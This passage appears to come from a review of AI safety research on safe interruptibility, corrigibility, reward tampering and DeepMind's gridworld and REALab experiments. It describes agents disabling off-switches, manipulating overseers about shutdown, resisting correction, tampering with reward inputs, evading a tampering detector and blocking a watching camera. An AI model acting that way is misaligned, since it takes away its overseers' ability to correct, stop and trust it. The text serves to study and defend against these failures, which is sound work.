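Here *h*<sub><*t*</sub> is the history that the interrupted agent has produced before step *t*. This is the strong form of the definition. The weak form requires only that the average difference up to step *t* approaches zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes if they become rare enough.

A safely interruptible robot would learn that carrying boxes is worth more than sorting them, and it would keep going outside in the rain, so the person would have to keep bringing it in.

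### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learning algorithm is safely interruptible can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After the agent receives reward *r* and reaches state *s*′, they update the table as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a)&\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]\\
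\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a)&\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

The learning rate α determines how far each experience changes the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action *a*′ that the agent takes.

Orseau and Armstrong show why this matters using a world with two states, the base and the field. At the base, the agent can rest for a reward of 0.9 or work for a reward of 1, and working takes it to the field. In the field, working gives a reward of 1 and resting gives 0, and an interruption forces the agent to rest. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, working all the time is worth 2 without interruptions, and resting at the base forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, going to the field is worth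 at most 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account will stay at the base.

Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. At the base, working is worth 2 and resting 1.9. In the field, working is worth 2 and resting 1. The agent works at the base, receives 1, reaches the field, and an interruption forces it to rest. With α = 0.5, its new estimate for working at the base is:

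| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | New estimate | What the agent now prefers at the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Work, the best action (2) | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2 | Work |
| Sarsa | Rest, the forced action (1) | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75 | Rest |
| Safe-Sarsa | Work, the agent's own choice (2) | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2 | Work |

A single interruption makes a Sarsa agent prefer to rest. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa's estimates converge to values that include the interruptions, although later experience could reverse a single bad update. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has forced a different action.

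The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover a robot that can fall off a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether every algorithm could be made safely interruptible so easily, including policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

### Why AIXI fails the test

The definition covers every initiation function, including one that never interrupts the agent. An agent can therefore satisfy it only if it eventually acts as well as possible when it is not interrupted. This property is called asymptotic optimality. Hutter conjectured that AIXI had the weak form of it, but Orseau disproved this in 2010. Orseau and Armstrong cite a later paper for the result, Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

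AIXI fails because it can stop exploring too soon. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, and AIXI assigns a 1% probability to another machine giving 1 in every cycle and a 99% probability to it giving nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the other machine once loses an expected 0.49 now and gains an expected 0.045 later. AIXI therefore never tries it, and if the other machine does give 1, AIXI gets only half the available reward forever. AIXI would fail the test even if nobody ever interrupted it, so its failure is not evidence that it would resist interruption.

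### An agent that keeps exploring

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments.

The proof starts with an environment where the action *up* gives a reward of 0.5 and *down* gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of *down*. But in a second environment, after a long enough run of *down* past that point, every further *down* gives a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it can't tell the two environments apart, and in the second it always falls short of the best possible value by at least a quarter of the maximum.

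An agent can achieve the weak form if it discounts future rewards by the same factor at every step, but some agents that look further ahead as they get older cannot. No computable deterministic policy can achieve the weak form, because a computable environment could simulate the policy and reward every action except the one the policy chooses.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a numbered list of all the environments in the class. It follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step *t*, it also has a 1/*t* chance of starting a burst of about log *t* random actions. It needs bursts because a single random action would not uncover a reward that requires a long series of unusual actions. The proof that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal has three steps:

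1. The agent moves down the list only when an environment makes a wrong prediction. It can't pass the true environment, so it eventually settles on one.
2. If acting on that environment were persistently worse than acting on the true one, some fixed number of well-chosen actions would expose a wrong prediction. The bursts eventually become long enough to include them, and one burst will almost certainly choose the right actions by chance. The agent would then abandon the environment, which contradicts the first step.
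3. The bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so they don't affect its average performance in the long run.

### Making the universal agent interruptible

Interruptions could undermine the second step by cutting the bursts short. Orseau and Armstrong therefore made the agent explore more often, with a chance of about 1/(2√*t*) of starting a burst at step *t*. At step 10,000, the chance is one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. They also kept the agent's policy fixed between bursts, mainly to simplify the proof. They proved that the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in all computable deterministic environments if θ<sub>t</sub> = 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1).

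Suppose that a particular series of τ actions would expose the agent's mistake, that it has |*A*| actions to choose from, and that someone presses the button all the time. The chance that a burst starts at step *k*, escapes interruption for τ steps and happens to choose the right actions is about

$$
\frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}\left(\frac{1}{\log k}\right)^{\tau}\frac{1}{|A|^{\tau}}
$$

Each of these chances is small, but their sum over all steps is infinite because any fixed power of log *k* grows more slowly than *k*<sup>1/4</sup>. So the agent will almost certainly have as many successful bursts as it needs. If it started bursts with probability 1/*k*, the sum would be finite whenever τ is greater than 1, and the agent might never discover its mistake.

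Orseau and Armstrong could have kept the original rate of exploration by using θ<sub>t</sub> = 1 − 1/log(log *t*), but they considered this "unsatisfyingly slow". The number of steps before the agent obeyed 90% of the time would have more than 9,000 digits. With their schedule, the agent reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps, but needs about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> to reach 99%.

The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. With two actions and a series of ten, the chance of a successful burst starting at step one million is about 2 in 10<sup>18</sup>. The proof does not carry over directly to random environments, because the agent abandons a hypothesis after a single wrong prediction.

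Later universal agents have stronger guarantees of optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal even in random computable environments, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Its optimality doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes as applying to deterministic policies.

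Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts its future reward directly, without a model of the environment. Like Sarsa, it learns the value of the policy it is following, so interruptions would probably bias its estimates too, unless someone modified the agent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An agent can be asymptotically optimal and still end up in disaster. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. Safe interruptibility has the same weakness, since it compares policies only from the agent's current history onwards.

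Exploration makes such disasters more likely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore until every conceivable event has either happened or become impossible for it to bring about, unless it can reach near-maximal reward and keep it forever. These events include the destruction of the agent and of its off switch, so an agent might break the switch while exploring even if it has no incentive to do so.

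The more serious limitation is that Orseau and Armstrong's agents do not foresee interruptions when they plan. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for the next 100 steps, and there is a 50% chance that someone will use a switch to stop it halfway. Disabling the switch takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. An agent that foresees the possible interruption expects to earn 75 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. An agent that assumes it will always choose its own actions expects 100 and 99 respectively, so it leaves the switch alone.

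Orseau and Armstrong present their theorem as a "counter-example" to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown, but it is a counter-example only for agents that make the second calculation. The theorem also requires the interruption to work through the agent's own actions. If a person carries the robot indoors, the interruption is part of the environment, and the robot can learn to avoid it.

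Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but made a similar objection. He wrote that the paper does not cover an AI that pursues future outcomes and realises that it must keep running to achieve them, and that an advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep that code. He thought the method was meant for algorithms that repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. This description is too narrow, because the universal agent plans ahead. His objection still applies to that agent, however, because the theorem does not cover what the agent would do if it could foresee interruptions or rewrite its own code.

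### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), published a year before the paper on interruption, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong tried to remove a planning agent's reason to resist shutdown. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

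To study a small part of this, they consider an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The agent has a normal utility function *U<sub>N</sub>*, which applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function *U<sub>S</sub>*, which applies if somebody does.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can manipulate them to change that chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so reduces the value of normal operation by 1.

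| Utility of shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage them (10%) | Provoke them (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Always adjusted to equal normal operation | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the agent tries to prevent it, and if it is worth too much, the agent tries to cause it, perhaps by doing something harmful. The last row uses utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's. When the programmers press the button, the agent receives *U<sub>S</sub>* plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

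$$
f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed},a]
$$

The agent then values every action as if nobody would press the button, so it won't give up any reward to make a press more or less likely.

For the same reason, the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it were writing software for construction machines, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them stop when someone pressed the button. Soares and colleagues think this fault is hard to fix because it follows from the way the correction compensates the agent.

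They also found that the agent might cause its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The agent could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin comes up tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin came up heads, so building the arm is worth 10.

A Q-learning agent would not build the arm, because it values tails at what it could earn afterwards without interruptions, which is 0 whether or not the arm presses the button. But it too places no value on a working button, and it would cut the button's wire to take a slightly better route to its goal.

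A forum post titled *indifference and compensatory rewards* describes both methods as compensating an agent for a change so that it neither resists nor seeks it. The agent receives extra reward equal to the difference between what it expects before and after the change. For an agent such as Q-learning, whose estimates do not depend on the policy it is following, this difference is zero after an interruption, so no compensation is needed.

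Soares and colleagues concluded that no known utility function met all their requirements for the shutdown problem. They also found it hard to define shutting down. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it suddenly stopped its machines. The 2016 paper solves an easier problem than the one they left open.

### Later versions

The 2016 definition does not carry over directly to several agents that learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car, which nobody has ever interrupted, learns to prevent Adam's interruptions by following too closely.

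El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions leave enough exploration and do not affect how any agent updates its estimates. Agents that observe one another's actions can meet this requirement with rules such as Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions generally can't, unless they detect interruptions and discard the interrupted experiences. Orseau and Armstrong warned about a similar kind of deletion, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in their setting, discarding these experiences doesn't change how the environment appears to behave.

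*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving the agent into a virtual world during an interruption. In a simulated grid with an ordinary interruption button, an agent learned to leave the tile with the highest reward, disable the button and return. When the button instead switched the agent into a virtual world, the agent still perceived itself on that tile while people moved it elsewhere, so it learned to stay there. The virtual world is in effect a delusion box that the designer controls, and the method works only as long as the agent can't tell the virtual world from the real one.

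DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included an off-switch test. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's chosen action, including damage the agent does to itself. They found that some algorithms ignore such changes, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action tries to disable its off switch, while Q-learning does not.

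Scheduled interruptions remain a problem for this approach. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent interrupted for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it assumes it will never be interrupted again. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

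## What did DeepMind's safety researchers keep of this framework, and what did they replace?

From 2017, DeepMind researchers studied many of the same failures in agents they could train. They kept several of the problems that Hutter's school had described and some of the proposed remedies, but stopped relying on an ideal agent that considers every computable environment.

### Old problems on small grids

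Leike and seven colleagues, including Everitt, Orseau and Legg, built nine simulated worlds for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In most worlds the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Every world has a hidden performance score, which measures how well the agent does what its designers want. The reward equals this score in some worlds and omits part of it in others.

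Three of the worlds restate problems from the theory of universal agents.

| World | What the agent can do | Earlier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Step on a button so that nothing can interrupt it in a corridor | Safe interruptibility |
| Tomato watering | Put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered | Delusion box |
| Whisky and gold | Drink whisky for a small reward and then move mostly at random | Self-modification |

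The tomato agent gets reward for each plant that looks watered. Every plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so an agent that doesn't use the bucket has to keep walking from plant to plant to water them. With the bucket over its head, the agent sees every plant as watered even as the plants dry out. The bucket works like a delusion box, except that the agent can't choose what it shows.

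In the whisky world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 for drinking the whisky, and it loses 1 point with each step. The whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it makes at random, to 90%. Drinking therefore raises the agent's total only if it delays the agent by fewer than five steps. This is a much simpler kind of self-modification than Orseau and Ring had studied, because it changes one number in the agent's program and does not change its goal.

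DeepMind (2017) said that the off-switch world uses the set-up of Orseau and Armstrong's paper, but the two set-ups match only loosely. An interruption in the paper makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, whereas the agent in the off-switch world has a 50% chance of getting stuck in the corridor until the episode ends.

### What the trained agents did

The researchers trained two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They ran each agent 20 times and left out the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

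Both agents learned to stand under the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. Ring and Orseau's argument assumed an agent that was already confident enough that it had a delusion box, whereas these agents found their equivalent, the bucket, by trial and error. On such a small grid, though, random moves soon lead to it.

In the other two worlds, the result depended on how the agent learned. Rainbow normally learns as Q-learning does, while A2C learns the value of its own behavior, as Sarsa does. A2C learned to disable the off-switch, although this gained it only about 4 points. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but only after the researchers trained it on the action the interruption forced instead of the one it had chosen.

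In the whisky world, the same habit harmed Rainbow. It drank the whisky because it valued the future as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. When the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule, it learned to walk around the whisky. An agent that ignores future changes to its own behavior therefore leaves its off-switch alone but doesn't protect itself from damage. Everitt and his co-authors had found the same trade-off in 2016 between their ignorant and realistic agents. The gridworld researchers left open whether anyone could design an algorithm without this weakness.

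The researchers had expected the failures, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for pursuing a score it can't observe. They argued that such failures deserve priority because an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward, whereas an agent that loses reward by falling into lava has an incentive to become more careful.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models, along with the available moves but no description of the goal or the reward. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which Çağatan and Zhao take as a sign that it exploited the false observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures.

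Good scores were sometimes misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score in the off-switch world, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile, got stuck, and concluded that it had picked the object up. All four models also scored well in the whisky world, where GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9 was above the estimated maximum of about 45. Either the estimate is too low or the whisky did the model little harm. A language model has no exploration rate of the kind the whisky was designed to change, so we may learn little about self-modification from this test.

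### How to read an incentive off a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for conclusions that would hold however capable the agent became, whereas an experiment on a grid shows what one agent does in one world. The paper, first circulated in 2019, uses causal influence diagrams instead of a universal agent.

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

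Consider an agent whose reward comes from a computer program that it might be able to edit. Its diagram begins with a square, *A*<sub>1</sub>, for its first action. Arrows lead from the square to two circles: *S*<sub>2</sub>, the state of the world after the action, and Θ<sub>2</sub>, the reward program at that time. From each circle an arrow leads to a diamond, *R*<sub>2</sub>, which is the reward. The agent can therefore affect its reward by two routes:

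$$
\begin{aligned}
A_1\rightarrow S_2\rightarrow R_2 &\qquad\text{(doing the task)}\\
A_1\rightarrow \Theta_2\rightarrow R_2 &\qquad\text{(editing the reward program)}
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if it is on a route of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Θ<sub>2</sub> is on such a route, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with the program. Removing the arrow from Θ<sub>2</sub> to *R*<sub>2</sub> would eliminate this reason if no other route passed through Θ<sub>2</sub>, whatever the probabilities in the rest of the diagram.

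The test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by editing it.

A second rule is that if every route from a variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it. Wiping a dirty fuel gauge, for instance, doesn't add fuel to the tank, but a driver might do it because a clear reading leads to better decisions.

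### The delusion box and self-modification, renamed

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that calculates its reward, or with the inputs that give this program information about the world. They say input tampering is what Ring and Orseau called the delusion box problem.

| Earlier problem | Place in the diagrams | What the agent influences |
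|---|---|---|
| An agent that changes its own goal | Reward function tampering | The program that calculates its reward |
| Delusion box | Input tampering | The information that the program receives |
| A boat that circles for points | Reward gaming, which the analysis leaves out | Neither, because the reward rule itself is wrong |

The 2017 paper on corrupted reward had grouped all three together. The new division separates tampering from the problem of writing a good reward rule, which the diagrams don't address.

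The diagrams can represent self-modification only in part. They can show an agent whose goal changes, but only if a decision maker freely chooses every action. So they cannot represent the Simpleton Gambit, in which a program that always takes the same action replaces the agent, or an agent whose code the environment deletes.

The remedies for input tampering are also old. One is Hibbard's idea of calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. Everitt and colleagues add a difficulty that Hibbard had not worked out, which is that training may change how the agent encodes its beliefs. Suppose an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 records this as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function written for the first encoding would then encourage the opposite behavior. Belief-based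 reward also works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, so Hibbard's problem of matching a description to the agent's model remains.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Their main proposal against reward function tampering is that the agent should use its present reward function to judge the future. They credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine in 2007, and also cite Dewey, Orseau and Ring, and the 2016 paper on self-modification. At step *k*, the agent's aim changes as follows:

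$$
\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)
$$

On the left, the program in place at each future step *t* scores the state at that step. On the right, the current program scores all of these states, so the agent can't raise its score directly by editing a later version of the program.

They illustrate the proposal with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward program wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the program. Two other tiles let the agent change the value of a rock or a diamond from −1 to 1. An agent that set both values to 1 would get 3 points per step with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area. Under the correct program, it would get 1 point per step for delivering only the diamond.

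| Agent | How it judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | By whichever program will be in place | Sets both values to 1 and gathers everything |
| TI-considering | By the current program, knowing that a changed program would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | By the current program, as if that program would guide all its later actions | Passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
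| Direct learner | By the user's true wishes, which it infers from what the user provides | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the program the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that program and gathers diamonds |

TI stands for time inconsistency, the proposal's main drawback. An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. For example, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, remove them to make room for diamonds.

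A TI-considering agent foresees this waste and tries to avoid it by preserving its present reward function. The diagram shows why, because one route through the later program remains:

$$
A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow A_2\rightarrow S_3\rightarrow R_3
$$

The later program affects the agent's next action, which affects a state that the current program will score. This agent is the 2016 paper's realistic agent under a new name, and it resists correction for the same reason. The TI-ignoring agent is based on Orseau and Armstrong's solution for interruptions. It accepts corrections, but it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents and can't prepare for foreseeable corrections.

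The direct learner can plan for new information about its task, but its designer has to specify a rule for how the user's words or actions relate to the user's true wishes. The agent never observes those wishes, so it can't check the rule. If the rule is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative. It may also interrogate the user by force if it has a strong enough incentive to get information.

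All the conclusions about the two current-function agents require the reward function to be private, meaning it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring's trading partner violates this condition because it reads an agent's code before agreeing to a deal. The agent would then have a reason to rewrite its reward function to look trustworthy. The newer analysis therefore sets aside some of the hardest cases from 2011, but it makes the assumption explicit as a missing arrow in its diagram.

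### What the diagrams gain and lose

Everitt and colleagues work with finite sets of states, actions and rewards, and with episodes of fixed length. This avoids both the incomputable sums in AIXI's equation and its dependence on a reference machine. A conclusion that an incentive is absent holds for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram, so a reader can dispute it by pointing to a missing arrow. The diagrams also made older claims more exact. Hibbard had shown that his remedy worked in particular examples, and Orseau and Armstrong had defined safe interruptibility without explaining how it would affect an agent's incentives.

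Causal influence diagrams require someone to know the structure of the problem before the analysis starts. AIXI instead considers every computable environment and learns which ones fit its experience. A diagram can include unknown quantities, but a person has to choose the variables, draw the arrows and decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. If an agent can influence its reward through a channel that nobody included, the diagram will wrongly show that it has no incentive to do so.

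The diagrams also don't guarantee that an agent will learn its task. They have no equivalent of the proofs about AIXI's prediction errors or about exploring agents. They make the reward function part of the world but don't fully embed the agent, which still acts and observes through separate, well-defined channels.

### Putting the reward inside the world

In the 2017 grids, the programmers had to build in each way of cheating. Kumar, Uesato and four colleagues, including Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, wanted tampering to arise from the ordinary physics of a simulated world. *REALab* (2020) describes their three-dimensional world, which has no separate reward channel. The agent reads its feedback from objects that it can push, carry or throw.

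One such object, called a register, consists of two blocks, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the system moves the other block to position 2 to report a reward of 2. If the agent pushes the other block to position 10, the agent reads a reward of 10 until the system next updates the register. If the agent drags the base block to −10 instead, the register reads 12, and every later reading is 10 too high.

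The mathematical model behind REALab extends the 2017 model of corrupted reward to any kind of feedback, including demonstrations and ratings, and keeps the true reward for judging the agent. Kumar and colleagues say many of their design choices came from Botworld, a simulation by Soares and Fallenstein in which everything, including an agent's own program, consists of registers.

DeepMind's safety researchers kept only part of the embedded view. They call REALab "partially embedded" because the agent can corrupt its feedback but can't alter its own code or the activity of its neural network. In Orseau and Ring's 2012 definition, the environment could change everything in the agent's memory. REALab is less general, but it allows experiments with neural networks.

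The block setup could not test one earlier idea, an agent that judges plans by its current reward function, because that agent has to receive a whole function and a pair of blocks can convey only one number at a time. The researchers also had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples that the agent was meant to collect, because when the blocks were too far away, the agent never learned that it could tamper with them.

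### From ideal agents to learning algorithms

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used REALab to test a remedy for tampering. They observed that most earlier work studied what an agent would do if it perfectly maximized some utility function. They instead studied which behavior a learning algorithm reinforces, because two algorithms can receive the same feedback and still learn different things.

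Their method uses approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent tries to get the highest approval at each step and doesn't plan for future approval. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

Suppose collecting apples deserves an approval of 1 and moving the register deserves 0, but moving the register adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

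| Action | Average feedback if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average feedback if it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Collect apples | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Move the register | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In the first case, the algorithm reinforces tampering. In the second, tampering inflates the ratings of both actions equally, so collecting apples keeps its lead of 1. For a standard learning method called policy gradients, the proof comes down to one line. If π is the policy, *k* the action the agent asks about and *c* the amount that tampering adds, the expected effect of *c* on the update is

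$$
\mathbb{E}\bigl[c\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]=0
$$

The first step is valid because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second factor is always zero because raising the probability of one action must lower the probability of others. The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. It would fail if the agent could persuade its supervisor to approve of one particular action.

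In the main test, agents collected small apples worth 1 and could open a door to a large apple worth 10. The returns in the table are true rewards.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
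| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true reward that it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% roughly measures how often agents disturb the blocks by accident. Decoupling helped, but most of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from short-sighted approval. An agent that didn't plan for later feedback moved the blocks only when it happened to pass them. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

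These figures are averages over just two training runs for most agents. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so this "supervisor" was much better informed than a person would usually be.

### What came from elsewhere

Other parts of DeepMind's safety work started from ordinary machine learning systems rather than universal agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, all from outside DeepMind, described accidents that might happen with these systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes four of its five problems: side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration and changes in the environment. It credits *Concrete Problems* directly for the side-effects problem. The fifth problem, how to supervise tasks that take a lot of effort to judge, was too hard to express as a grid.

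Learning from human preferences also began with a practical problem, that people often can't write down a reward function for what they want. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg and three others had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior. A neural network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. In 2018 Leike, Everitt, Legg and others made this the basis of a research programme called reward modelling. For tasks too difficult for people to judge alone, they proposed training other agents in the same way to help.

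The older theory contributed an argument here more than a method. Everitt and his co-authors pointed out in 2017 that learning from such comparisons is a form of decoupled feedback, one of their remedies for corrupted reward. Everitt and colleagues later described their work as complementary to reward modelling, because they study how to stop an agent from tampering with a well-designed reward model.

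Side effects were a new subject for Orseau and Legg, who worked on them with Krakovna. In the grid for this problem, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay, or take a longer route and push it to the right, which the agent can later undo by pushing it back. The agent earns more reward by taking the shorter route, but the hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner.

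In 2018 Krakovna, Orseau, Legg and others proposed penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. But with this penalty, a robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. Their later version makes a new comparison at each step, so the robot has no reason to undo the rescue. The measure uses states and the routes between them, and needs no prior over programs.

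### How much influence can anyone show?

The best evidence that the older theory influenced this work is that the later papers explicitly reuse it. Everitt and colleagues equate input tampering with the delusion box, note that their TI-considering agent was previously called "realistic", and write that most of their design principles were already in the literature. REALab's mathematics extends the 2017 model, and decoupled approval combines the 2017 paper's decoupled feedback with Christiano's idea of rating proposed actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* restates problems from Orseau, Ring and Armstrong in three of its worlds, and cites the relevant papers for each.

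Authorship is weaker evidence that DeepMind's researchers kept the framework, because researchers can take up new methods without bringing their old theory with them. Four of the eight gridworld authors came from Hutter's school, as did two of the four on the reward tampering paper. But so did two of the six on the 2017 paper on human preferences, whose method can be understood without knowing about AIXI.

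Some plausible links between the framework and DeepMind's safety research are only inferences. Orseau and Ring's 2012 definition of an embedded agent may have shaped REALab, but Kumar and colleagues name Botworld as the closest earlier platform. Orseau's work on agents that avoid traps may have prepared him to think about irreversible side effects, but his working on both doesn't establish this. DeepMind's researchers mainly took problems and remedies from the framework. None of the DeepMind experiments described here used the universal prior.

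### The work in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 DeepMind was planning its safety work around neural networks trained with current methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Legg, Everitt and Krakovna co-wrote with others, concentrates on misuse by people and on AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. Its defences against such systems include using AI to help people supervise AI, and monitoring a system and restricting what it can do in case its training has failed.

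The same year, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") again separated short-sighted learning from far-sighted approval. Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to maximise only the reward for their next step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. An agent trained this way has no incentive to take a step just because it sets up a later trick that the overseer would miss. One of their tests was a grid in which an agent could block the camera that watched it. A drawback of the method is that the agent can't discover a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't recognise its early steps as useful.

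Research on causal diagrams has returned to a question that Orseau and Ring left open, how to tell an agent from the rest of the world. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A thick wall that protects a pattern would not count as an agent by this definition, although it could come out best under the 2012 one. To apply the new definition, a researcher has to be able to change what a system's actions do and see whether the system adapts.

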